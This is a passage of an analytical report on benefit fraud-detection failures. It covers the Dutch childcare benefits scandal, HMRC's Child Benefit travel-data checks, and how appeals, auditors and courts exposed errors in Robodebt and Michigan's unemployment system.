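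A computer match at least points to a fact that someone can check, such as when Ruth earned her wages. A score of 0.85 means only that an application shares features with others that were wrong, so the official has to search for a mistake without knowing whether there is one.

The office told the authority that officials did not know why the system had selected a case. This had some merit, because an official who learns that a family lives 40 kilometers from its childcare may focus on the distance and pay less attention to the rest of the file. But without the reasons, officials could not see that a score partly reflected the applicant's nationality, so they could not allow for it. They also could not tell parents why they were being checked.

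Officials could examine the details the parent had entered, or ask for documents by phone, by letter or at a counter. As the office described this work, most of the further evidence came from the parent, although the childcare provider would also have had records of hours and payments.

Amnesty International states that a family's benefits were suspended as soon as the model selected the family. The authority's report, which Amnesty cites for this, found only that a manual check could delay payment of the new amount. It also found that the office paid any arrears once an official had approved the application. Even a delay could hurt a family with a €1,000 childcare bill due that month.

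### Investigations of childcare agencies

Other parents came under suspicion because of the agency they used. In 2013 the tax office set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to find people who organized fraud on behalf of others. In childcare it mostly investigated providers, including agencies that place children with host parents.

The team worked from tips sent by municipal health services, the police and other parts of the tax office. Someone might report that a host parent was looking after too many children or that the recorded hours were inconsistent. Sometimes several parents' accounts had been accessed from one internet address within a short time.

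Staff then collected data on the parents connected with the tip, including their income, children, bank accounts and nationality. From 2014 they summarized the results in a document called a quick scan, which they discussed at a meeting held every two weeks. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that there was no fixed policy for what happened next and that staff relied mainly on their expertise and experience. The tax office said that it did not use the risk model to choose these cases, though the team sometimes looked up the parents' scores.

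A childcare center in Almere complained that half of its parents had lost their benefit, and that almost all of them were of foreign origin. Nextens, a Dutch tax trade publication, relayed the story from the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper Trouw. This was the center's own account, but it fits the National Ombudsman's earlier conclusion, in 2017, that the tax office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness.

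False records at an agency do not show which families claimed too much, or which of those families knew it. Suppose an agency serves 100 families and has invented hours for 10 of them. If the tax office stops payments to all 100, it is wrong about 90. Independent verification would have meant checking, for each family, whether the child had attended and who had paid. The agency's attendance sheets would have been weak evidence because the agency was the suspect, but officials could have compared them with bank records or asked the host parents.

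### A missing €500

A small fault could lead the tax office to reclaim a family's entire benefit and stop future payments. According to Amnesty, which drew on an advisory committee's report and the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough, as was a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution.

Suppose a parent named Marieke has childcare costs of €12,500 a year. The state pays 80 percent, or €10,000, and Marieke has to pay the other €2,500. At the settlement she can prove she paid €2,000. She may have paid the last €500 in cash, or she may never have paid it. Under the all-or-nothing rule she must repay the full €10,000.

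Under a proportional rule, she would owe €400. She can prove that she spent €12,000 on childcare, €10,000 from the benefit and €2,000 of her own. Eighty percent of the €12,000 is €9,600, which is €400 less than the benefit she received. The all-or-nothing rule makes her repay the full €10,000, 25 times as much, even though her child attended the childcare and the benefit went to pay for it.

The rule was hardest on the poorest parents, because they had received the most benefit. The table shows what three families would owe if each had a childcare bill of €12,500 and could not prove it had paid its full contribution.

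| State's share | Benefit received | Parent's contribution | Debt under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | €12,000 | €500 | €12,000 |
| 80% | €10,000 | €2,500 | €10,000 |
| 33.3% | About €4,160 | About €8,340 | About €4,160 |

The government had some reason to insist on the contribution, because if parents paid nothing, an agency could bill for invented hours without giving them a reason to object. That risk justifies investigating a missing €500, but hardly reclaiming €10,000 from a parent whose child was really there.

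Checking the facts more carefully might not have helped Marieke. An official who called the childcare center might have confirmed that €500 was missing, and she would have owed the same amount. In Australia and Michigan the agencies often had people's earnings wrong, but in the Netherlands an official could have the facts right and still impose an absurd debt. To protect Marieke, a reviewer would have needed the authority to reduce the debt, but Amnesty found that the policies left little or no room to adapt to a family's situation.

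Over several years and several children, the sums became very large. When parliament's second inquiry presented its report in 2024, its chair, Michiel van Nispen, spoke of letters telling people to repay €125,000 in a short time (House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents its findings*). A family that had received €25,000 a year for five years would have reached that total.

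### The label of intent

If Marieke could repay in installments over two years, she would pay about €417 a month. The tax office refused such plans to parents it had marked for "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and demanded the whole sum at once.

According to Amnesty International, citing the 2020 inquiry, once officials had classed a parent as a fraudster, the office added this label by default if the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. It did not verify the individual cases. Thousands of parents had applied for payment plans, and the €3,000 threshold helped the office process them faster.

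Under the all-or-nothing rule, a large debt did not even show that the parent had made a large mistake. With a proportional settlement, Marieke would have owed €400, far below the €3,000 threshold. The rule raised her debt to €10,000, and if an official had also labeled her a fraudster, the office would have treated that debt as grounds for assuming intent. Every debt in the table is above the threshold. The other threshold was no better, because a family with several children in childcare could quite normally receive more than €10,000.

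Some people lost the right to a personal payment plan because staff misread a checkbox on a form. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, a safety analysis of the scandal by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes the checkbox, which was called "1x1". The tax office ticked it by default for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return, to show that their cases needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection center believed that it marked proven fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan.

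The office could also fine parents up to 100 percent of the supposed fraud, according to Bouwmeester. If it had fined Marieke the maximum on the full amount, she would have owed €20,000 over a missing €500.

### What parents and officials could not see

The office asked parents for more evidence but often would not tell them what was missing. Amnesty, citing the Ombudsman and the 2020 inquiry, reports that the office consistently refused to explain its decisions. Amnesty also reports that it gave inadequate and incorrect information and obstructed legal procedures. The inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that for many years parents had no chance of proving their innocence.

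In a proper notice, the office would have told Marieke that it could not find a payment of €500 for April. She could then have asked the center for a receipt, or admitted that she had forgotten to pay. If the office tells her only that her evidence is insufficient, she may send another hundred pages about the wrong months. The office can reject those too, and even an official who reads them all carefully will not find the missing payment.

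Enbergs and colleagues found that several divisions recorded and updated suspicions in a central database, each in its own way. Caseworkers could not tell who had entered a warning, who had changed it or whether anyone had acted on it. A caseworker might have seen two warnings about a parent without knowing whether they came from the same source. The 2024 inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives concluded that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores and unlawfully processed data had made the harm worse.

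The tax office also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on it, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. Until 2019 the office used data from the list to train and test these models, so an unproven suspicion about one person could affect other people's scores.

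Officials had little incentive to clear anyone. The tax office had to show that its new fraud detection methods paid for themselves, which it did by recovering money from supposed fraudsters. Both parliamentary inquiries criticized this arrangement, and the 2024 inquiry found that it encouraged agencies to look for more fraud even where none existed. In Marieke's case, the office recovered €10,000 if an official rejected her explanation, and €400 or nothing if the official accepted it.

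### The use of nationality

The risk model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, whatever other nationality they had. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document the use of this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax office said its use had begun in 2013. The director of the benefits division stressed that lacking Dutch nationality was never enough by itself for a high score.

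Nationality is somewhat relevant to eligibility, because a foreigner must be living in the country lawfully to receive the benefit. The authority objected that the office's measure was needlessly crude. A German mother registered with the city of Utrecht could qualify just as a Dutch mother could, yet the model gave her a higher score. The office could instead have asked whether an applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or held a valid residence permit. The authority concluded that the indicator was unnecessary and discriminated by nationality.

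The minister of finance said the office had added the indicator because of what earlier inspections had found. Such findings can be misleading if officials inspect one group more often. Suppose Dutch and foreign applicants each submit 1,000 applications, and 5 percent of each group's applications contain mistakes. Officials check 100 Dutch applications and find 5 with mistakes, then check 300 foreign ones and find 15. If the office counts every unchecked application as correct, foreigners appear three times as likely to make mistakes. The minister did not say how officials had chosen whom to inspect, so it is unclear whether this happened. The office dropped the indicator in 2018 after finding that it no longer helped predict mistakes.

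The fraud team used nationality more directly. The tax office had linked false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people to an internet address at a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In January 2014 benefits staff responded by requesting data on all Ghanaian citizens who had recently applied for benefits, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The staff wrote in their summary that they had found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The office said it took no further action against Ghanaian applicants, but the authority could not confirm this.

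A month later two identity numbers from an earlier fraud investigation became active again, and staff requested data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. They classified 246 as risky and decided to send them a special letter. The authority found these searches discriminatory as well, but it did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination.

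In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision on penalties, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the minister of finance €2.75 million. It imposed €1 million for the indicator in the model, €1 million for using nationality in fraud investigations, and €750,000 for needlessly keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The minister had accepted the findings.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens set the fines high partly because the tax office had misled it. In July 2017 the head of the tax office wrote that the office held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits division did not tell the authority until April 2019 that these statements were wrong or incomplete. When it set the fines, the authority estimated that the violations had probably affected hundreds of thousands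 of people to some degree, and perhaps more than a million. Most of them only had their data stored or used, so this is not an estimate of how many were falsely accused.

The authority also held that the model had not made automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts, because an official assessed each application the model selected. It reached this conclusion even though the official did not know why the model had selected the application.

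### Algorithm or law

Amnesty presents the scandal mainly as a case of discrimination by an algorithm, while the parliamentary inquiries put more weight on harsh laws, political pressure and the way officials applied the rules. The two explanations overlap. Amnesty says it does not attribute all the harm to discrimination and examined the algorithm because few others had. The Dutch House of Representatives inquiry found that the use of data to fight fraud had violated people's right to equal treatment.

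The strongest evidence for Amnesty's view comes from the tax office's own records. The data protection authority found there that the model raised the scores of people who were not Dutch and that the fraud team searched for people by nationality. In January 2021 the government conceded that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated. Amnesty goes further than the authority and calls this racial profiling. It argues that nationality is part of ethnicity, and it cites officials who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

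However, the model probably did not select most of the victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent officials about 7,200 from 2013 to 2018, and some of those must have contained real mistakes. Bouwmeester estimates that 26,000 parents were victims. This comparison is rough, since the office may have checked more than 100 applications in some months. But the fraud team's cases began with tips about agencies and did not depend on the model.

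Scholars sometimes confuse the model with the fraud team's searches. Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality, but according to the data protection authority, the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they had a second nationality. The fraud team's searches did include second nationalities, so his description fits those searches better.

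The evidence for parliament's view is that the all-or-nothing rule and the intent label applied no matter how a parent had come to the office's attention. Because of them, a missing signature could ruin a family of any nationality. The 2024 inquiry traced some of the faults in the law back almost two decades, well before the model existed. It also blamed members of parliament and journalists for demanding toughness, and the administrative courts for failing to protect people.

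Most likely, the law and the office's practices determined how much a parent lost, while the model and the fraud team's searches affected which parents were at risk. Amnesty wants the government to ban nationality data from risk scoring and to stop using self-learning algorithms for decisions that affect people's rights. The 2024 inquiry recommended a right to personal contact with officials and an end to treating mistakes as fraud. Without the nationality indicator, Marieke would still have owed €10,000. A proportional rule would have reduced that to €400, but the German mother in Utrecht would still have been more likely to face a check.

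## Britain: the effect of removing and restoring one check

In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, several safeguards failed together, which makes it hard to estimate how many people any one of them would have protected. A British case allows a rough estimate. Between 2024 and 2026 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax department, ran much the same computer match in three stages. HMRC checked payroll records before contacting anyone in the first stage, dropped that check in the second and restored it in the third.

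HMRC also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. If the family moves abroad without reporting it, HMRC can go on paying for years. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in its investigation *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC had no reliable way of finding these families until it began using travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

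### Why someone at home can seem to be abroad

Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office before each international flight. The Home Office compared these details with HMRC's list of claimants and sent HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. It advised HMRC that the records could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for further questions.

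The travel details show only that someone intended to fly. Britain does not collect border records of departures, and the systems the Home Office uses to share data do not hold its records of arrivals. Someone who books a trip but stays at home can therefore look like an emigrant. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* described a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and business travelers who changed their plans without canceling the outward journey.

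Return journeys caused errors too. In the first two stages the match covered only flights, so it missed the return of people who flew out and came back by ferry or train. A claimant living in Newry, a few miles from the Irish border, could also fly from Belfast to Spain for a week, fly back to Dublin and take the bus home. The Home Office would have a record of her leaving but none of her coming back, and 12 weeks later she would be a raw hit.

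Niamh works at a hospital, which reports her pay to HMRC through Pay As You Earn, the system for deducting income tax from wages. A member of staff who checks these records will see that she has worked in the UK since her supposed departure. This is independent verification, although the evidence is indirect, and Niamh doesn't have to do anything. Staff need some judgment, because a payment might be a pension, or the employer might have staff abroad. The check doesn't help her neighbor, who is self-employed, or a parent who has no job.

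### The pilot and the rollout

HMRC tested the match from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 raw hits. HMRC dropped 79 for simple reasons, for example because the claimant had died or no longer received the benefit. Experienced staff removed another 527 after looking at payroll records. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and decided that 2,245 of those claimants were ineligible.

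Even in this pilot, HMRC suspended the benefit when it opened an enquiry, and only then wrote to tell the claimant and ask for proof of residence. If no answer came, it made a default finding and ended the benefit. The 1,411 claimants who turned out to be eligible temporarily lost payments even though the payroll check was working. The US act of 1988 would have required an agency to verify the facts, send a notice and wait before stopping payments.

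HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had handled similar small exercises this way, and that the law let it suspend a benefit when eligibility was in question. An internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gave another reason, "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". A letter warning that payments would stop in a month might have worked nearly as well.

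The pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in wrong payments. HMRC calculated that the full program would save about £14 for every pound it cost, compared with the minimum of £3 the government usually expects. HMRC began the wider rollout in August 2025 without the payroll check.

The table sets out the three stages. The figures for the relaunch come from Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive.

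| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, from August 2025 | Relaunch, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check before an enquiry | Yes | No | Yes |
| When payments stopped | When the enquiry opened | When the enquiry opened | After a month without an answer |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | About 4,100 by July 27 |
| Found ineligible | 54% of raw hits investigated (61% of enquiries) | 38% of raw hits investigated | Almost half of about 650 closed enquiries |

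By the last full week of October, HMRC was opening more than 5,000 enquiries a week. Calls from the people affected rose from 132 in the week of September 15 to 3,205 in the week of October 27, and HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls by February. Journalists and members of Parliament took up the complaints in mid-October, and HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month.

It then trained its new staff to do a simplified payroll check and used this to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. It let other claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, gave everyone four more weeks to answer, and apologized.

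HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC cited this small sum when discussing claimants' experience. But people had to show financial loss or distress to qualify, and HMRC linked compensation mainly to complaints, so the figure would not include a family that borrowed money for a month and never complained.

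### A decision at a workshop

HMRC removed the check at a workshop in May 2025, attended by operations staff, analysts and policy officials. It had planned to use tax credits staff experienced in this kind of work, but they were not available in time. It hired temporary staff instead and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process, where it could stop HMRC from permanently ending someone's benefit but not from suspending it.

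John-Paul Marks, the chief executive, gave a somewhat different account in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), saying that staff had wanted to streamline the process as it grew and had wrongly thought the change would make no material difference. Both accounts may be true, but the shortage of trained staff better explains why HMRC dropped this check. The pilot had needed only 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. Still, HMRC trained the new staff in a simpler version of the check within weeks once the complaints began, so it could presumably have done so in the summer.

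No senior official was responsible for the exercise as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change. HMRC had predicted that the match would place a "small additional administrational burden" on eligible claimants. This prediction left out the lost payments, although it describes a request for documents fairly well.

A government board that oversees data sharing had advised the Cabinet Office, a central government department, to approve the pilot and later the wider rollout. HMRC did not tell the board that it was dropping the check, because it considered this an internal matter that arose after the Home Office had shared the data. The board had therefore recommended the expansion based on pilot results that HMRC had achieved with a check it no longer planned to use. The board's role did not include supervising what departments did with the results of data sharing, but it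 told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear of major changes after a pilot.

### What the payroll check caught

In the pilot, HMRC investigated 4,183 raw hits after the first simple exclusions. Of these, 1,938 were false positives, made up of the 527 people whom the payroll check cleared and the 1,411 who showed that they were eligible after their payments had stopped. The share that the check caught was therefore:

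527 ÷ (527 + 1,411) = 27 percent

The watchdog's rounded percentages give nearly the same answer, about a quarter. The check removed 12 percent of all matches, and 46 percent of those investigated were false positives.

This calculation assumes that HMRC's final decisions were right. Some of the 2,245 people it found ineligible may have been living in Britain but failed to answer. If a tenth of them were, HMRC undercounted the false positives and the check caught only 24 percent of them. The share would also be lower if some of the 527 lived abroad while staying on a British payroll.

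The check protected only a minority because many parents are not on a payroll. Without it, HMRC would have suspended all 4,183 people, and 46 percent of the suspensions would have been wrong, compared with 39 percent of those it actually made. In the rollout, after HMRC dropped the check, 59 percent were wrong. If the two groups were otherwise alike, dropping the check explains only about a third of the increase from 39 to 59 percent, so something else must also have changed.

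The later payroll check gives a second estimate. It cleared 5,327, or 38 percent, of the 14,156 people whom HMRC had recognized as false positives by April 2026. HMRC said this version was less rigorous and tended to favor the claimant, which would make the share too high, but it also missed anyone who had already sent in proof, which would make the share too low. If the check had come first and cleared 27 to 38 percent of them, it would have spared about 3,800 to 5,300 families. At least 8,800 others would still have lost payments they were entitled to, and they needed time to answer before the money stopped.

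### Other changes between the stages

The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months. In the rollout, the Home Office searched the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only afterward. Someone who flew to Canada in 2022 and came home by ferry could become a raw hit, as could a parent claiming for a child born after the trip.

HMRC had also lengthened the form from 14 questions to 73 for people who had traveled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighboring countries). The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify people who kept their right to the benefit under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU. HMRC sent the longer form, without testing it, to everyone who had flown to one of these countries, probably a majority of those in the rollout. Niamh would have received it after her week in Spain.

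The longer form probably made some eligible people give up, which would have increased the number found ineligible. Confirmation by phone reduced that number, because it let people keep their benefit on weaker evidence. HMRC thinks phone confirmation explains why it found a smaller share of people ineligible in the rollout than in the pilot. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) called the rollout "not comparable with the pilot" and considered the pilot the best evidence of how well the match worked.

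HMRC's explanation is plausible, but the gap it has to explain is large. At the pilot's rate, about 12,800 of the 23,794 people would have been ineligible, and HMRC had found about 9,300 by July 2026. Easier confirmation could explain the whole gap only if some 3,500 ineligible people had kept their benefit. The five-year search probably explains part of it.

The Northern Ireland border accounts for a few hundred of the extra mistakes, a small share. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found that 744 of the people, or 90 percent, were eligible. At the pilot's error rate, there would have been about 380 false positives. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to show the problem. But the gaps in the records of travel through Ireland were already documented, so HMRC did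 not need a pilot to discover them.

The 38 percent found ineligible also depends heavily on people who did not reply to HMRC. At the end of December 2025, HMRC had found about 1,000 people ineligible and had 10,000 enquiries open. Two months later it had found 9,600 ineligible, while the number confirmed eligible had grown by 900. Marks had told the committee in January that HMRC treated people who did not respond to calls or letters as having left the country, so most of the 9,600 were probably found ineligible by default.

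A claimant's failure to reply was better evidence of ineligibility in Britain than in Michigan, where people often did not know anything was wrong. A parent still living in Britain who stops receiving £27 a week has a reason to call HMRC, while one who has moved abroad has much less reason to. Even so, silence does not prove that a particular parent was ineligible. By July the number found ineligible had fallen by about 300, as claimants sent more evidence and asked HMRC to reconsider.

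### Conflicting counts

HMRC's published figures for eligible claimants changed so much that they seem to contradict one another. Marks's September letter restated the early ones.

| Date of the count | Eligible, as first published | Eligible, as restated |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |

The figures rise within each column because HMRC was working through the cases. The columns differ because HMRC had mistakenly counted people whom it screened at the start but never investigated, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the March letter in which Marks corrected the figures. The widely repeated statement that HMRC restored more than 70 percent of the payments comes from the uncorrected December count.

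A National Audit Office press release gives another low figure, "over 8000" eligible people who lost payments without warning. This apparently counts the 8,829 people whom HMRC individually confirmed as eligible but leaves out the 5,327 whose payments it restored after the payroll check. The two groups add up to 14,156, and by July the total had reached about 14,400.

In a second written answer in January, *Child Benefit*, Tomlinson (2026) said HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by the payroll check from those who had sent evidence. The total is therefore more reliable than the split between the two groups. This makes the 38 percent estimate for the later check less reliable, but it does not affect the 27 percent from the pilot, where the payroll check came first.

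### The relaunch

Since March 2026 HMRC has again been checking payroll records before it opens an enquiry. Claimants then have a month to answer before their payments stop, and another month before HMRC decides whether to end the benefit. The first form is shorter and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. The data match now covers travel by ferry and through the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who left through Ireland. At first HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team reviewed how staff handled each case.

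Almost half of the about 650 enquiries closed by July 27 ended in a finding of ineligibility, compared with 39 percent for the rollout by then. The share may well rise, because in the rollout eligible people's cases closed first, and only 8 percent of all cases closed by the end of November 2025 had ended in a finding of ineligibility. So many things changed in March that the result cannot isolate the effect of the payroll check. Eligible people whom HMRC still contacts now keep their payments if they answer within the month.

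The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had complained in March that the government was not doing enough to assure the public that it used data appropriately against fraud. After the watchdog's report in June, the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, praised HMRC for piloting the match but was more critical of the rollout, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. The committee opened its own inquiry and asked for written evidence by July 3 (Public Accounts Committee, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026).

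HMRC had projected savings of £366 million over five years. In September Marks told Parliament to expect less than the roughly £350 million in the 2024 budget, and said HMRC might recover some of the shortfall by extending the period in which it looks for people who have left the country. A longer period could again include people who went abroad and returned years ago. HMRC says it would exclude anyone whose absence came before the benefit award and would take steps to avoid investigating the same person twice.

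## Appeals, auditors and courts: how the errors came to light

An appeal can correct one person's case, and an outside report can describe thousands, without changing how the agency treats the next person. In Australia, members of an appeals tribunal began rejecting averaged debts in 2017, but the department went on raising them until late 2019. The Dutch tax office kept its all-or-nothing rule for about six years after the National Ombudsman first reported on the harm caused by its repayment demands. HMRC, by contrast, stopped opening new enquiries about two weeks after journalists and members of Parliament took up families' complaints.

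### Individual appeals

Suppose Ruth, the warehouse worker, disputed her false Australian debt of A$6,300 during Robodebt. She would first have to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, which the department required but the law did not. A review officer would then review the case. She could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could decide the whole matter afresh, only after that review.

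She also needed a formal decision to appeal against, and the department often avoided making one. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calls this deliberate. He estimates that one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, or about 400 of the 794,000 in the Royal Commission's count. The department had not labeled those cases, so to find them officials had to search debt files for people who seemed to have earned exactly the same amount every fortnight.

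The tribunal ruled against income averaging in about 210 cases. Its first-level hearings were private, it did not publish the decisions, and each decision applied only to the case it settled. If someone won, the department would cancel that person's debt, but it could still average the income of a co-worker who had lost the same job on the same day.

The department could have appealed the 210 decisions to the tribunal's second level, where the hearing and the ruling would have been public, but it appealed none of them. The Royal Commission found that the department held back to avoid a ruling it would have had to apply to everyone. An agency confident of its legal position would have had good reason to appeal at least once, because a win would have settled the question in its favor.

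Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024. The new one can publish anonymous versions of its decisions, and its president must tell ministers about problems that seem to affect many people. Carney thinks these changes close the main loophole, but they still depend on people appealing and on the tribunal using its powers. The tribunal had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July.

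In Michigan, an appeal did not reliably stop the Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On December 3, 2014, the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency passed the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. On June 16, 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. He had been entitled to all the benefits. The agency eventually read the information he had submitted and declared its findings "null and void" on September 30.

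Winning an appeal did not always settle the case. Blanche Jackson of Detroit successfully appealed a fraud finding in 2016 and then received a bill for $4,000, according to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin*.

### What the 8 percent figure means

The best-known figure on these appeals comes from Michigan's Auditor General, who reported in February 2016 that judges had affirmed 8 percent of the appealed fraud findings. In the other 92 percent of cases, judges had reversed, dismissed or modified some findings and sent others back to the agency. A judge who modifies a finding may remove the penalty but leave the overpayment, and one who sends a case back has not yet decided it. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* therefore goes too far in describing the people in all of these cases as presumed innocent.

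The share of all fraud findings that were wrong may differ from 92 percent, because the people who appealed were not typical of everyone accused. To appeal, people had to know about the accusation, and the auditors found that many had never received notice of it. They also had to act within 30 days, and many had to take time off work for a hearing in person. People who knew they had done nothing wrong had the most reason to go to this trouble, while those who had lied to the agency might have preferred to avoid a hearing.

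The share of fraud findings that judges affirm on appeal does not by itself show how many findings were wrong, because it also depends on who appeals. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 findings and 700 are wrong. If 10 percent of the wrongly accused and 2 percent of the rightly accused appeal, judges hear 70 wrong findings and 6 correct ones. If they decide every case correctly, they affirm 6 of 76, or 8 percent. They would also affirm 8 percent if 500 findings were wrong and 23 percent of the wrongly accused and 2 percent of the rightly accused appealed. When the agency later reviewed 62,784 of its findings, it reversed 70 percent.

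Appeals can also make a practice look better than it is. If Carney's two Australian figures count cases in the same way, the tribunal rejected averaging in only about half of the cases that reached it, even though the legal objection applied to every debt based on an average. In some of the other cases, the department may have already recalculated the debt properly, or the tribunal member may not have seen the problem.

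The 8 percent was still a serious warning. Judges sided with the Michigan agency in 21 percent of appeals that did not involve fraud, so it was losing most appeals of every kind and lost most often on fraud, its gravest accusation. The backlog of appeals had grown to more than 26,000 by April 2015, four months before the agency switched off the automatic findings.

The hearings also cast doubt on the staff reviews that followed. John Philo, whose legal center represented many of the accused, told Michigan Public in 2016 that he had seen dozens of cases in which the official who had signed the finding told the judge, "I can't find a basis for fraud." If Philo was right, some officials examined the evidence properly only when they had to defend their findings.

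### Auditors and ombudsmen

An auditor can look at thousands of cases together, including those of people who never appealed. Michigan's Auditor General found in February 2016 that the state's unemployment agency had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its approvals and added fraud penalties. In a second audit that April, the auditors said the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before making them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

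By then the agency had already stopped making fraud findings automatically, so the audits were more useful to people it had accused earlier. Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, urged the state to contact everyone accused since 2013 and repay those who had wrongly lost money. He warned that the state could otherwise lose federal funds. The governor's office replied that state law prevented it from reopening cases more than a year old. Levin said the US Labor Department disagreed, at least where the agency had not followed federal rules. The state later reviewed tens of thousands of cases, most of them more than a year old.

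The Dutch National Ombudsman had already warned the tax office more than once. Bouwmeester lists a 2013 report on how repayment demands affected vulnerable families, a 2015 report on the need to consider individual circumstances, and a 2017 report on the severe hardship that followed when the office stopped a family's benefit and reclaimed all of it. The all-or-nothing rule stayed in place for another two years after the 2017 report. The Ombudsman also found in 2017 that the office sometimes took years to deal with objections and hindered parents who tried to reapply.

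An ombudsman can recommend a change but cannot order one. After the Australian Ombudsman's 2017 report, the letters improved but averaging continued, partly because officials had misled his investigators about the legal advice. Carney also puts some of the blame on the Ombudsman's office, noting the Royal Commission's finding that the office had left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports.

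For a long time, only a few Dutch members of parliament acted on the Ombudsman's reports. Ministers routinely refused their requests for documents, saying the documents contained "personal opinions on policy". Those few members kept asking, and parliament's 2020 inquiry finally set out the full extent of the affair. The government resigned on January 15, 2021.

### Courts in Australia and the Netherlands

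Robodebt lost its legal basis in the case of Deanna Amato, whose pay Centrelink had averaged over a full year although she worked for only half of it. On November 27, 2019, Justice Davies of the Federal Court ruled, with the government's consent, that the department's decision was irrational in the legal sense because it had no evidence tending to prove that she owed the debt. The order concerned only Amato, but the reasoning applied to any debt based on averaged income alone. The department stopped raising such debts that month.

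Australian courts have moved much faster before. Carney points to a 1977 case in which the High Court, the country's highest, took only months to decide a challenge to the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits over the summer. Under Robodebt, the department had averaged income for more than four years before the order in Amato's case.

The class action *Prygodicz* is named after Katherine Prygodicz, who had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. In 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of the case and called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration". He had to decide whether the settlement was fair to the people affected, so he did not rule on the underlying claims.

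For years, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, a division of the Council of State, held that the law required the tax office to reclaim the entire benefit, and it overturned lower courts that read the law more leniently. Each ruling gave the office another reason to continue, since officials could say that the court required full repayment.

On October 23, 2019, the Council of State reversed its position in two judgments. It held that the law did let the tax office decide how much to reclaim, and that the consequences for the parent must not be disproportionate to the purpose of the decision. The office could now reclaim €400 instead of €10,000 from Marieke, the parent who could not prove she had paid the last €500 of her contribution. The court was reinterpreting existing law, so it could presumably have ruled this way years earlier.

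The Council of State also advises on new laws. When the government drafted the childcare benefit law in 2004 and 2005, the Council recommended a hardship clause to prevent "grave injustices". The clause would have let officials soften a decision in an individual case, but the government left it out. The Council's judges could have given more weight to this advice when parents came before them.

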